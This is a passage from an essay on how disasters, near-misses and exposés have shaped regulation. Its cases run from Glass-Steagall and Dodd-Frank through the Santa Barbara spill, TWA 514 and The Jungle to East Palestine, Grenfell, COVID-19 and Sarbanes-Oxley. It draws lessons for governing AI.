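People also disagree about what counts as loosening. The best-known American case involves the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Congress repealed the separation in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. The Heritage Foundation's *The Myth of Financial Market Deregulation* objects that Congress only amended the Act, and that federal regulators oversaw both kinds of firm before and after. Dagher himself doubts that the repeal contributed much to the boom.

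Romano's view is nearly the opposite of Dagher's. She describes a ratchet, in which each crisis adds new laws on top of the old ones and Congress rarely removes any. A repeal faces the same obstacles as any other law, and large banks that have paid to comply may welcome rules that keep out smaller competitors. Hail and colleagues' data fit Romano's view better, since they found only 13 clearly deregulatory events.

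Romano and Dagher disagree largely because they measure different things. Romano looks mostly at laws and written regulations, which accumulate. Dagher includes how strictly officials supervise and enforce, which can change without a vote. In the United States, governments have also treated institutions differently from restrictions. Congress ended the separation of commercial and investment banking after 66 years, but the deposit insurance created by the same 1933 Act has survived every boom since, and so has the SEC.

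### The cycle since 2008

In July 2010, about two years after the worst of the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. It created an agency to protect borrowers. It also required large banks to undergo stress tests and hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Opposition grew as the economy recovered. In February 2017, nine days after the Dow Jones share index first passed 20,000, President Trump ordered a review of financial rules.

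Congress loosened the Act in May 2018, raising the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Two other sizeable banks failed within two months.

The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors, but it also found that the changes after 2018 had weakened supervision. *The Long and Short of U.S. Bank Regulations* (Mahmood, 2024) classifies 50 American banking laws since 1927 as tightening or loosening, and weights them by how often newspapers mentioned them. Tightening came after the crises of the 1930s, the 1980s and 2008, and was followed by calmer periods. Loosening tended to come before bank failures, even after Mahmood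 allowed for growth in lending. But American banking has had only four waves of failures in a century, which is very few to generalise from.

The tightening stalled after the 2023 bank failures. In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks. The banks campaigned against the plan, and regulators had not adopted it when the government changed in January 2025. In November 2025 regulators relaxed a rule that made the largest banks hold capital against all their assets, however safe, arguing that it discouraged banks from holding government bonds. The change applies from April 2026.

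The response was probably weak partly because few voters lost anything. The government protected even the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and charged the cost to other banks. In survey data from 2001 to 2011, Dagher found that the countries that tightened their rules most were those where a banking crisis had cost the government most.

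## Near-misses and exposés: reform without mass death

Banking crises seem to lead to stricter rules when they cost governments a great deal. But the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody and the chemical release at Seveso caused no immediate deaths, yet both led to major changes. If this happens often, the AI executive who told Stuart Russell that governments would need a Chernobyl overestimated how bad an accident would have to be. A smaller accident might be enough, or even a near-miss, in which only luck or a last safeguard prevents a disaster. An exposé might also be enough, in which a journalist, campaigner or insider publishes evidence of hidden danger or wrongdoing.

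### Two oil spills and a burning river

On 28 January 1969 an oil well blew out beneath a Union Oil platform off Santa Barbara, California. About three million gallons of crude escaped, killing thousands of seabirds but no people. Federal officials had let the company line the well with less steel casing than their rules normally required. Television viewers across the country saw volunteers trying to clean oil off dying birds.

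Congress passed two relevant laws within 15 months of the blowout, but it had already been working on both subjects. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Senator Henry Jackson introduced his version three weeks after the spill, but a congressional white paper had proposed a national policy in 1968. In April 1970 Congress also made companies pay for cleaning up oil spills, up to a limit, an idea it had been considering since the tanker *Torrey Canyon* broke up off Cornwall in 1967. The Santa Barbara spill probably helped both laws pass, but it had little effect on their content.

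On 22 June 1969, oil and rubbish caught fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio. Many Americans give the fire much of the credit for the Clean Water Act of 1972. In *Fables of the Cuyahoga*, the law professor Jonathan Adler (2002) considers much of that story a myth. Firefighters controlled the fire within 30 minutes, and it did about $50,000 of damage. Cleveland's main newspaper gave it five paragraphs on an inside page. No photographer arrived in time, so *Time* magazine illustrated its article with a picture of a much worse fire from 1952.

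According to Adler, the river had already burned at least ten times since 1868, and Cleveland had begun to clean it up. In November 1968, the city's voters approved $100 million for the cleanup by two to one.

Adler may be generous to Cleveland. In *The Fable of Federal Environmental Regulation* (2004), he argues that state and local governments should make more environmental policy, and the popular story of the fire supports federal control instead. A federal report still ranked Cleveland's river among the country's most polluted in October 1968, and Adler accepts that federal intervention probably sped up the cleaning of rivers in many places. But his evidence about the fire itself is strong, and it is hard to see how such a small fire could have been the main cause of a law that Congress passed more than three years later.

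The river's history also helps test whether deaths matter for reform. A fire there in 1912 killed five men but led to no national reform, while the 1969 fire killed nobody and became a national symbol of pollution. Adler explains the difference by the public's concern about pollution, which had risen sharply by the late 1960s, when people were looking for such symbols.

The third accident had a clearer effect. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 10 million gallons of oil. The grounding killed nobody. Congress had been arguing about a general oil-spill liability law since the mid-1970s, largely because the House and Senate disagreed over whether it should override stricter state laws. Seventeen months after the spill, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place.

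The Act also phased in double hulls for oil tankers (AI Impacts, *Examples of Warning Signs*, 2023). A double hull has a second steel skin inside the first, so a rock can tear the outer one without reaching the oil. This idea also predated the Alaskan spill. In 1977, after a series of tanker accidents, President Carter proposed double bottoms for tankers, but an international conference the next year settled for cheaper measures. A double hull might not have prevented the Alaskan spill, but it would probably have made it much smaller.

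The Act dealt almost entirely with the accident, even barring some tankers from Prince William Sound. AI Impacts notes that public concern about climate change rose soon afterwards, but judges the rise mostly unrelated to the spill.

### The warning before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were still far from the airport. They took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer in. The profile drawing on their chart didn't make that clear. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

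Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it through United's new anonymous safety reporting programme, and the airline warned its other pilots. According to ASRS (1996), the newsletter of the reporting system that grew out of the crash, somebody also notified the FAA, though the usual account is that the warning stayed inside United. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system, says in AOPA's *Secret is safe* that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". There was no established system for passing it on to other airlines.

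The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975 and received nothing for six months. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union argued that somebody else should receive the reports, and the FAA turned to NASA, which does research and has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976.

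Anyone in aviation can send NASA a safety report. At least two analysts read it to identify the hazard, and if the problem is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. Before adding the report to a database, they remove details that could identify the reporter, often replacing the airport with "ZZZ". The FAA is not allowed to use a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

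If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake in another way, for example from radar records, the pilot can usually avoid a fine or suspension by proving that he sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years. AOPA reports that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

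NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards in its first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By 2017 it was receiving more than 94,000 reports a year. These figures can't show whether flying has become more dangerous, because people choose whether to report, and ASRS warns against treating the reports as a representative sample. But the reports sometimes lead to hazards being fixed before anyone dies. When mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert dazzled passing pilots, reports to NASA led to an alert, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

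NASA can only pass on warnings, so the FAA can still ignore them, as it did with its own data before the collision over the Potomac. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes compulsory reporting for AI, with a government agency that could order companies to make changes.

The reporting system now lets people learn from thousands of near-misses, but the FAA acted only after 92 people had died. A task force of senior pilots had recommended such a programme in the early 1970s, and the United crew's near-miss at Dulles had then shown the need for one.

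### Why a lucky escape can make people bolder

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied why people so often fail to learn from near-misses. In one experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission had failed.

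In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley put participants in charge of a rover on Mars. Participants learned that a severe storm was 95 per cent likely and that driving through one had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels, so the chance of losing the rover by driving on was 38 per cent. The only difference between the groups was a paragraph, given to half the participants, saying that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of those who read it chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others, according to a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen.

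Taking comfort from earlier escapes can be reasonable. If each storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the rover, it would survive three storms only about 22 per cent of the time, so a rover that had survived three might well be tougher than the engineers thought. But the participants don't seem to have reasoned this way. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people who knew about near-misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

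Experts make the same mistake. In a later study with Matthew Cronin, the researchers asked members of the public and risk specialists about flood insurance and hurricanes (summarised in Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*). In both groups, people who had escaped a flood by chance bought less insurance than people without that experience, and some bought none. Those who had escaped a hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate before the next one.

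The effect of a near-miss depends partly on how people interpret it. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes a "resilient" near-miss, which looks like proof that the defences worked, from a "vulnerable" one, which looks like a disaster that almost happened. People take more precautions when they see the event as vulnerable. But AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, reports that near-misses reassure people far more often than they alarm them.

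Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. In 1996 officials in South Carolina evacuated people before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Researchers cited by Dillon found that this false alarm had little influence on whether people left before Hurricane Fran later that year. A study Madsen co-wrote on two decades of unmanned NASA missions found that staff recognised more near-misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, according to Design World.

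These studies mostly concern people deciding for themselves or their employer. In a legislature, members and lobbyists will argue over what a near-miss means, so the public will usually hear both interpretations. But the industry can point out that nobody was hurt, while its critics have to describe a disaster that didn't happen. This is a reason to doubt Krueger's hope that less harmful AI incidents will persuade governments.

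### *The Jungle* and the two laws of 1906

An exposé avoids part of this difficulty because it can describe harm or wrongdoing that has already occurred. In October 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams began a series in *Collier's* magazine on patent medicines, which companies advertised and sold directly to the public. He showed that some popular remedies were mostly alcohol and that syrups for soothing babies contained opiates. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published as a book in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, where Sinclair had spent several weeks among the workers.

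President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act and the Meat Inspection Act on 30 June 1906. Members of Congress had been introducing bills on impure food since 1879, and the Senate passed the food and drug bill on 21 February 1906, a few days before Sinclair's book came out. Adams's articles could have influenced that vote, along with women's clubs and Harvey Wiley, the government's chief chemist, who had campaigned for the bill for years. Popular accounts often credit Sinclair with both laws, but his book can only have helped the food and drug bill once it was in the House, where earlier versions had also run into trouble.

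Sinclair had much more influence on the meat law. Federal inspectors already checked some meat, largely to satisfy foreign buyers, but no strong bill covering meat sold to Americans was close to passing. Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had written. Senator Albert Beveridge introduced a bill in May, and the Senate passed it within days. The large packers fought it at first, but as the public lost confidence in their products, the packers came to see federal inspection as a way to restore that confidence. They accepted the law on condition that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Smaller competitors found it harder to comply than the large packers did.

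Sinclair had wanted readers to care about the workers, whose injuries and poverty take up far more of the novel than the meat does, but Congress did nothing for them.

Adams had exposed lies and hidden ingredients, and Congress wrote a food and drug law mainly about labels. Besides lacking any safety check on new drugs, the law left other large gaps. Makers of medicines had to state on the label whether a product contained certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol or opium, but they didn't have to show that it worked. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a supposed cancer treatment, that the law covered false statements about a medicine's contents but not false claims that it cured disease. Congress banned fraudulent claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, which was difficult. The law still didn't cover cosmetics or medical devices.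 The government generally had to find a dangerous product after it had gone on sale and prove its case in court.

### General Motors and Ralph Nader

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that carmakers knew how to make crashes less deadly but spent their money on styling, and that they blamed drivers to keep attention off the cars. His first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors, for a suspension design that he said made drivers lose control.

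Congress had already required safety features in 1964 for cars that the federal government bought for itself. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff, which Nader was advising, had been holding hearings on road safety since early 1965. In March 1966 President Johnson sent Congress a bill that would have allowed, but not required, the government to set standards for new cars.

General Motors then hired private detectives, who followed Nader and questioned his acquaintances about his politics and sex life. When reporters found out, Ribicoff summoned the company's president, James Roche, who admitted the investigation and apologised at a televised hearing on 22 March. The scandal made Nader famous, and the public could now see the dispute as a giant company trying to silence one critic. Sales of the book rose, and senators found it much harder to defend the industry's promise to regulate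 itself.

Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, just over nine months after the book appeared. Both chambers had first passed it without a dissenting vote. Unlike Johnson's original bill, it required the government to issue safety standards, and the first ones included the seat-belt rule that took effect in 1968.

Congress would probably have passed some law on car safety without Nader. His book supplied a detailed case against the manufacturers, and the scandal over the detectives General Motors hired to investigate him helped turn a weak bill into a strong one. Government tests in 1972 found that the early Corvairs, whose handling he had criticized, handled no worse than comparable cars, but the law didn't depend on his being right about them.

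### Tuskegee

In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in about 400 black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors didn't tell the men what they had and kept them from effective treatment, even after penicillin became standard in the 1940s. The researchers wanted to follow the disease until the men died and then examine their bodies.

Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Service, objected internally in 1966 and again in 1968. A panel reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. Buxtun then gave the story to the Associated Press, which published it in July 1972. The study ended within months.

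Some protections already existed. In the 1960s doctors at a New York hospital had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. AI Impacts reports that this scandal led more hospitals to set up research review committees. From 1966 the Public Health Service also required such reviews for outside research it funded. Senator Walter Mondale had proposed a national commission on medical ethics in 1968, but Congress hadn't created one.

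The National Research Act followed in July 1974, two years after the story broke. It gave the review committees a legal basis and set up a commission to work out ethical principles, which the commission published in the Belmont Report. Senator Edward Kennedy had wanted a permanent national board to regulate experiments on people, but Congress made the commission temporary and applied the new requirements only to institutions that received federal money. As with the meat law, the exposé led Congress to act on a problem that officials had known about for years, but reformers didn't get everything they wanted.

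### What a lesser event needs

The events that led quickly to strong laws usually had a culprit the public could name. For Sinclair's exposé it was the meatpackers, for the Alaskan spill it was Exxon, and for Nader's it was General Motors, which incriminated itself by having him investigated. At Dulles, by contrast, United's crew had misunderstood an ambiguous chart and clearance, so the public had nobody in particular to blame.

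Vivid evidence helps people see a danger that has killed nobody, or has killed people slowly, even if some details are inaccurate, as with the photograph of the wrong fire. But the near-miss at Dulles left no wreckage, and the United crew didn't know about it until they had landed.

Having a bill already drafted left lawmakers with less work to do after Santa Barbara, the *Exxon Valdez* and Nader's book. But reform didn't always require one. In 1906 Beveridge wrote a meat law in a few weeks, though he could build on an existing inspection service. A proposal also wasn't enough by itself, since the pilots' task force had recommended a reporting system before TWA 514 crashed.

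These cases are famous because they led to reform, so they can't show how often events short of a disaster have that effect. Most near-misses and many exposés probably change nothing. But the cases do show that Congress can create a safety regime without a sudden disaster, even against a powerful industry. The vehicle safety law is the clearest example, because no particular crash prompted it. However, about 900 Americans were dying on the roads every week when Nader's book came out. He had to persuade the public that carmakers shared the blame for those deaths, while campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe have to persuade people that one could happen.

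## Disasters that brought no lasting reform

Any estimate of how often disasters lead to laws has to include the ones that changed little, but scholars tend to study the ones that led to reform. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Shock*, present ten case studies of how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, they say they chose cases where some change in regulation had typically followed. They also list events that perhaps changed little, including mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy.

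That list shows that such a verdict can change. In June 2022 Congress passed a modest gun law, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

A disaster can fail to bring lasting reform because the legislature passes nothing, a later government weakens the new rules, or officials don't act on a clear warning.

### East Palestine: a bill that never got a vote

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, a town of fewer than 5,000 people, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. According to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*, 38 cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Three days later, officials feared an explosion and had toxic chemicals from five tank cars drained and burned, which sent a black cloud over the town. The derailment, like the accident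 at Three Mile Island, killed no one.

Within a month, senators from both parties had introduced a Railway Safety Act. J. D. Vance, now the vice president, co-wrote it, and Donald Trump supported it. A Senate committee approved the bill that spring. But only seven Republicans publicly backed it, two fewer than it needed to overcome a filibuster, its Democratic sponsor Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). The Senate never voted on it. Cantwell blames Republicans and railroad executives. Jon Husted, a Republican who now sponsors the bill with her, told News 5 Cleveland (2026) that it had "lost a little momentum".

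The sponsors introduced a third version in February 2026. It would require trackside detectors for hot bearings every 15 miles on average, compared with about 25 now, and at least two crew members on each train. It would also apply stricter rules to more hazardous materials. In May a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transport bill, its best result so far (Chris Deluzio's office, 2026). But in July the chair of a Senate committee was leaning against attaching it to any short extension of the existing transport law (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). Congress then passed such an extension to gain time for negotiations, along with government funding to 11 December (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*).

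Some things changed without a law. In March 2023 the large railroads promised to space detectors about 15 miles apart on important routes and to stop trains at a lower bearing temperature. In 2024 federal regulators required two-person crews on most trains and required railroads to tell firefighters more quickly what a train is carrying, though they had begun work on both rules before the derailment. The railroads' trade group told TribLive (2026) that the industry was in its "safest era ever".

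The bill's detector rule might have prevented the accident. About 20 miles earlier, the train had passed a detector that recorded a hot bearing, but the temperature was below the company's limit for stopping the train. A better-placed detector or a lower limit could have caught the problem in time.

### West, Texas: a rule that changes with the president

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, detonated the ammonium nitrate stored there. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The Board found that firefighters' training materials hadn't adequately warned them that the fertiliser could explode in a fire.

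The EPA's risk-management rule covered the depot's ammonia tanks, which survived, but not the ammonium nitrate. OSHA had considered adding ammonium nitrate to its own process-safety rule in the late 1990s but dropped the idea in 2001. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board counted 167 accidents with reactive chemicals and asked both agencies to cover such chemicals, as its *West Preliminary Findings* recount, but neither agency did.

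President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in August 2013, and the EPA finished a stricter rule on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office. The agency rescinded most of the new accident-prevention requirements under President Trump in December 2019 and restored many of them under President Biden in March 2024. In February 2026, with Trump in office again, it proposed to withdraw or weaken most of the restored requirements. In August the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule before the end of the year. In late September the campaign group Earthjustice, which opposes the change, still described it as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

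Under the 2024 rule, some companies must study whether they could use a less dangerous chemical or process, and some must then adopt safeguards. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the EPA estimates that its proposal would save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year. Most of that, about $169 million, would come from not having to put such measures in place.

The EPA says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rules have reduced accidents or would do so. But it repealed most of the 2017 prevention requirements before companies had to comply, and it gave companies until May 2027 to meet the main ones from 2024, so there could hardly be any data on their effect. Even with full compliance, the evidence would take years to collect because deaths are rare. Earthjustice counts 113 deaths at covered plants since 2004, or about five a year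 across roughly 12,000 sites.

None of these versions added ammonium nitrate to the EPA's list. The Chemical Safety Board again asked for it to be added in 2016. By then, fertiliser dealers were already fighting OSHA over a different part of its rule. Their trade group, quoted by the Texas Farm Bureau, said that applying that part to retail depots would cost more than $100 million without making anyone safer. Texas passed its own law on storing the chemical, but the Board judged the state's efforts "not entirely adequate", according to the Texas Tribune (2016).

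### Deepwater Horizon: most of the rules survived

The blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and sent nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed, had failed to seal the well.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department soon broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety, and it tightened its drilling rules within months. Congress did less. The House passed a drilling safety bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012 Congress sent most of the pollution fines from the spill to the Gulf region for restoration. Congress had also mainly discussed relief money after the hurricanes that Birkland studied.

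The rule aimed most directly at the failed equipment came in April 2016, six years after the blowout. It set standards for blowout preventers and required more independent checks and monitoring from shore. The Trump administration relaxed it in 2019, but by its own count left 274 of the 342 provisions unchanged, and the Biden administration restored some of the rest in 2023. The rollback was smaller than the EPA's. The Interior Department could issue and change the rule without Congress, which made the reform quicker to adopt and easier to weaken.

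### Lakanal House: the warning before Grenfell

On 3 July 2009 a faulty television started a fire in Lakanal House, a 14-storey block of council flats in south London. Panels that the council had fitted below the windows burned through within minutes, and the fire spread to other floors. Six people died, three of them children.

In March 2013 the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for building rules. She advised him to make the government's fire safety guidance clearer, particularly on how fire spreads over outside walls, and to encourage landlords to consider sprinklers in tower blocks. A coroner can require a reply but can't force anyone to act. Pickles replied that new guidance would appear in 2016–17.

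The new guidance still hadn't appeared on 14 June 2017, when a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people. Contractors had fitted the cladding in 2015 and 2016, so prompt guidance could have reached them in time. It might not have been enough, because the public inquiry found that the walls already broke the building regulations and that manufacturers had misled buyers about how their products burned. But in 2024 the inquiry also found that the department responsible for the guidance had been so committed to deregulation that it had delayed or ignored even matters of life and death.

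The six deaths at Lakanal led to a promise to revise the guidance. After a similar danger killed 72 people at Grenfell, the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall blocks of flats, and Parliament created a building safety regulator in 2022. Lakanal therefore supports the AI executive's pessimism better than most cases in the record do.

### COVID-19: millions of deaths and an unfinished treaty

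COVID-19 killed far more people than all these accidents combined. Governments reported about seven million deaths to the World Health Organization, which estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone. Governments still don't have a correspondingly strong system for preventing pandemics, which suggests that the number of deaths does not determine the strength of the response.

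In June 2024 the WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, which legally oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The amendments created a higher alert level, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to help countries carry out their duties. They took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, nearly three and a half years after agreeing to negotiate one. The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, calls it the first binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness, but points out that nobody can directly enforce it and that the United States is not taking part.

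Negotiators also left the agreement's most contested provision for later. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of new pathogens, and in return participating drug companies would set aside a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO, at least half of it free. The details were to go into an annex, targeted for May 2026, and no country could sign the agreement until governments had adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

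Countries gave up little to comply with the treaties that followed Chernobyl, but under the Pandemic Agreement, rich countries are expected to share vaccines when their own voters most want them. This proved hard during COVID-19, when wealthy governments bought much of the early supply and COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines fairly, fell short of its goals.

Governments also spent little on preparing for the next pandemic compared with the cost of the last one. In September 2021 the White House proposed a preparedness plan costing about $65 billion over seven to ten years, or about 1.4 per cent of the roughly $4.6 trillion Congress had by then approved for pandemic relief. Congress never fully funded the plan, though in December 2022 it created a permanent White House office for pandemic policy. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects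 worth nearly $500 million. Some of the first COVID-19 vaccines used mRNA technology.

Nobody has settled where the virus came from, either. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group leaned towards an animal origin but couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, because China hadn't supplied data it had asked for. The answer matters for policy because an animal origin would point to the wildlife trade and an accident to laboratories, but governments could guard against both without waiting for it. The United States has acted on the laboratory risk, with a presidential order in May 2025 that restricted federal funding for some dangerous research on pathogens. But The Option Space argues that the dispute and the rivalry between the United States and China hindered the kind of quick technical cooperation that followed Chernobyl.

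### Why the response fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how the public loses interest in a problem. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts know about the problem before the public does. A dramatic event then alarms people and makes them confident that somebody can solve it. Next, they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines, another problem takes its place, and the old one gets only occasional attention. Downs thought this happened mostly with problems that hurt a minority and have causes that benefit many other people or a powerful few.

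East Palestine fits Downs's account well, since a small town suffered and much of the economy depends on freight trains. COVID-19 fits less well, because it disrupted nearly everyone's life. The account also leaves out companies, whose lobbyists can follow a technical dispute at the EPA for a decade, after most voters have lost interest.

Opponents of reform also gained arguments when the cause of a disaster was disputed. In 2016 federal investigators concluded that the fire at West had been set deliberately, and the EPA cited this when it reconsidered its rule. Ammonium nitrate is dangerous to store however a fire starts, but the finding made the explosion look less like a failure of regulation.

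The lack of a ready remedy explains fewer of these failures than Kingdon's model might suggest. The railway bill was ready within a month, the coroner told Pickles what to revise, and the Chemical Safety Board had recommended that regulations cover reactive chemicals 11 years before the explosion in West. COVID-19 was the only case in which governments lacked a remedy they could agree on.

*Policy Shock* recommends standing agencies of experts that investigate crises and propose reforms. The United States already had such agencies for railways and chemical plants, but they can only recommend changes.

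In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland compared aviation security, earthquakes and hurricanes. Officials had studied many weaknesses in airport security after earlier attacks, but Congress overhauled the system only after 11 September 2001. In a 2009 article, he argued that people often write "lessons learned" reports to show that somebody has done something, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Pickles's promise of new guidance similarly answered the coroner without changing what builders could do.

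### What so few cases can support

The Option Space compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19 to find out when a crisis leads to an international agreement. It concluded that five conditions help:

- A trusted institution already exists that can bring governments together and draft a treaty.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests point the same way.
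- A workable solution is ready.

The list of five conditions is plausible, but four cases are too few to establish it. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. According to The Option Space, Chernobyl and the ozone hole had essentially all five, so they can't show which ones mattered. Three Mile Island lacked cross-border harm, a shared political interest and a solution that other countries needed, so any of the three could explain why no treaty followed. Separating their effects would require pairs of crises that differed in only one condition.

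The ozone case may even count against one of the five. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists had a strong theory by then, but they hadn't yet confirmed that those chemicals caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

The results also depend on what counts as an agreement. The Option Space treats the 2003 SARS outbreak as a crisis that produced no new binding treaty, but the outbreak led to the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding. The newsletter describes its list as a rough map, not a predictive model. Its main concerns about AI are the missing institution and the difficulty of proving what caused an accident.

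A few cases are enough to refute the claim that disasters always produce lasting rules. Estimating how often they don't would require a complete list of accidents above some level of harm, with the same number of years allowed for each response. The equal time matters because Congress took nearly six years to respond to the *Sultana*, and less than four have passed since East Palestine.

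## How good are laws written after a disaster?

People who want AI rules before a disaster often also argue that laws passed after one will be bad, because frightened legislators write too fast, aim at the wrong cause and go too far. If so, a country that waits suffers the disaster and then gets a poor law as well. But legislators can also panic over an exposé or an alarming forecast, so the same complaint applies to some extent to laws prompted by warnings.

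### Sarbanes-Oxley and the charge of haste

The best-documented case of haste is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounting. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. In June, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. The Senate passed a tougher bill in July, House Republicans dropped their own version, and President George W. Bush signed the act on 30 July, three months before the midterm elections.

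*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examines four of the Act's requirements. The Act required the directors who oversee a listed company's audit to have no other ties to the company, and it stopped the company's auditor from selling it most kinds of consulting. It also banned company loans to executives and made chief executives certify the accounts personally.

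Much of this had been proposed before. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Clinton, had tried for years to stop auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audited, and had settled for a partial ban in 2000. Researchers had therefore had time to study these ideas, and Romano tallied their findings. Of 25 studies on auditors doing other work for their clients, 19 didn't support a ban, and three of those found that audits were better when the auditor also did other work. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found that making every member independent didn't improve the company's performance or the honesty of its accounts. A few suggested that having a member who understood finance helped more, but Congress only required companies to disclose whether they had one.

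The loan ban was newer and received even less thought. A Senate committee had proposed that companies disclose such loans. An amendment on the Senate floor turned the disclosure requirement into a ban, without debate.

Counting studies is a rough method. A study can miss a real effect because it has too little data, and most of the American figures on auditors' consulting fees went back only to 2000. Frauds as large as Enron's are also so rare that a rule might be worth having even if it made no visible difference to the average company. Still, Romano's finding is a problem for the view that a crisis law will be good if it was proposed before the crisis. Levitt's full ban had not passed earlier because it lacked support. After the scandals it had enough support, and Congress passed it without re-examining the evidence.

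*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes part of this account. It follows seven major American financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief law of 2020, and finds that proposals rarely pass unchanged because sponsors have to alter them to win votes. But a change that wins votes needn't improve a law, as the loan ban shows. Romano's later, more systematic study of procedure, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, reports that banking laws passed after crises often had no hearing and reached the House floor under rules that limited amendments. Important laws passed in calmer times usually came up under open rules or by unanimous agreement. This is good evidence that Congress deliberates less after a crisis, but it doesn't show whether the resulting laws work worse.

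### Coffee's reply

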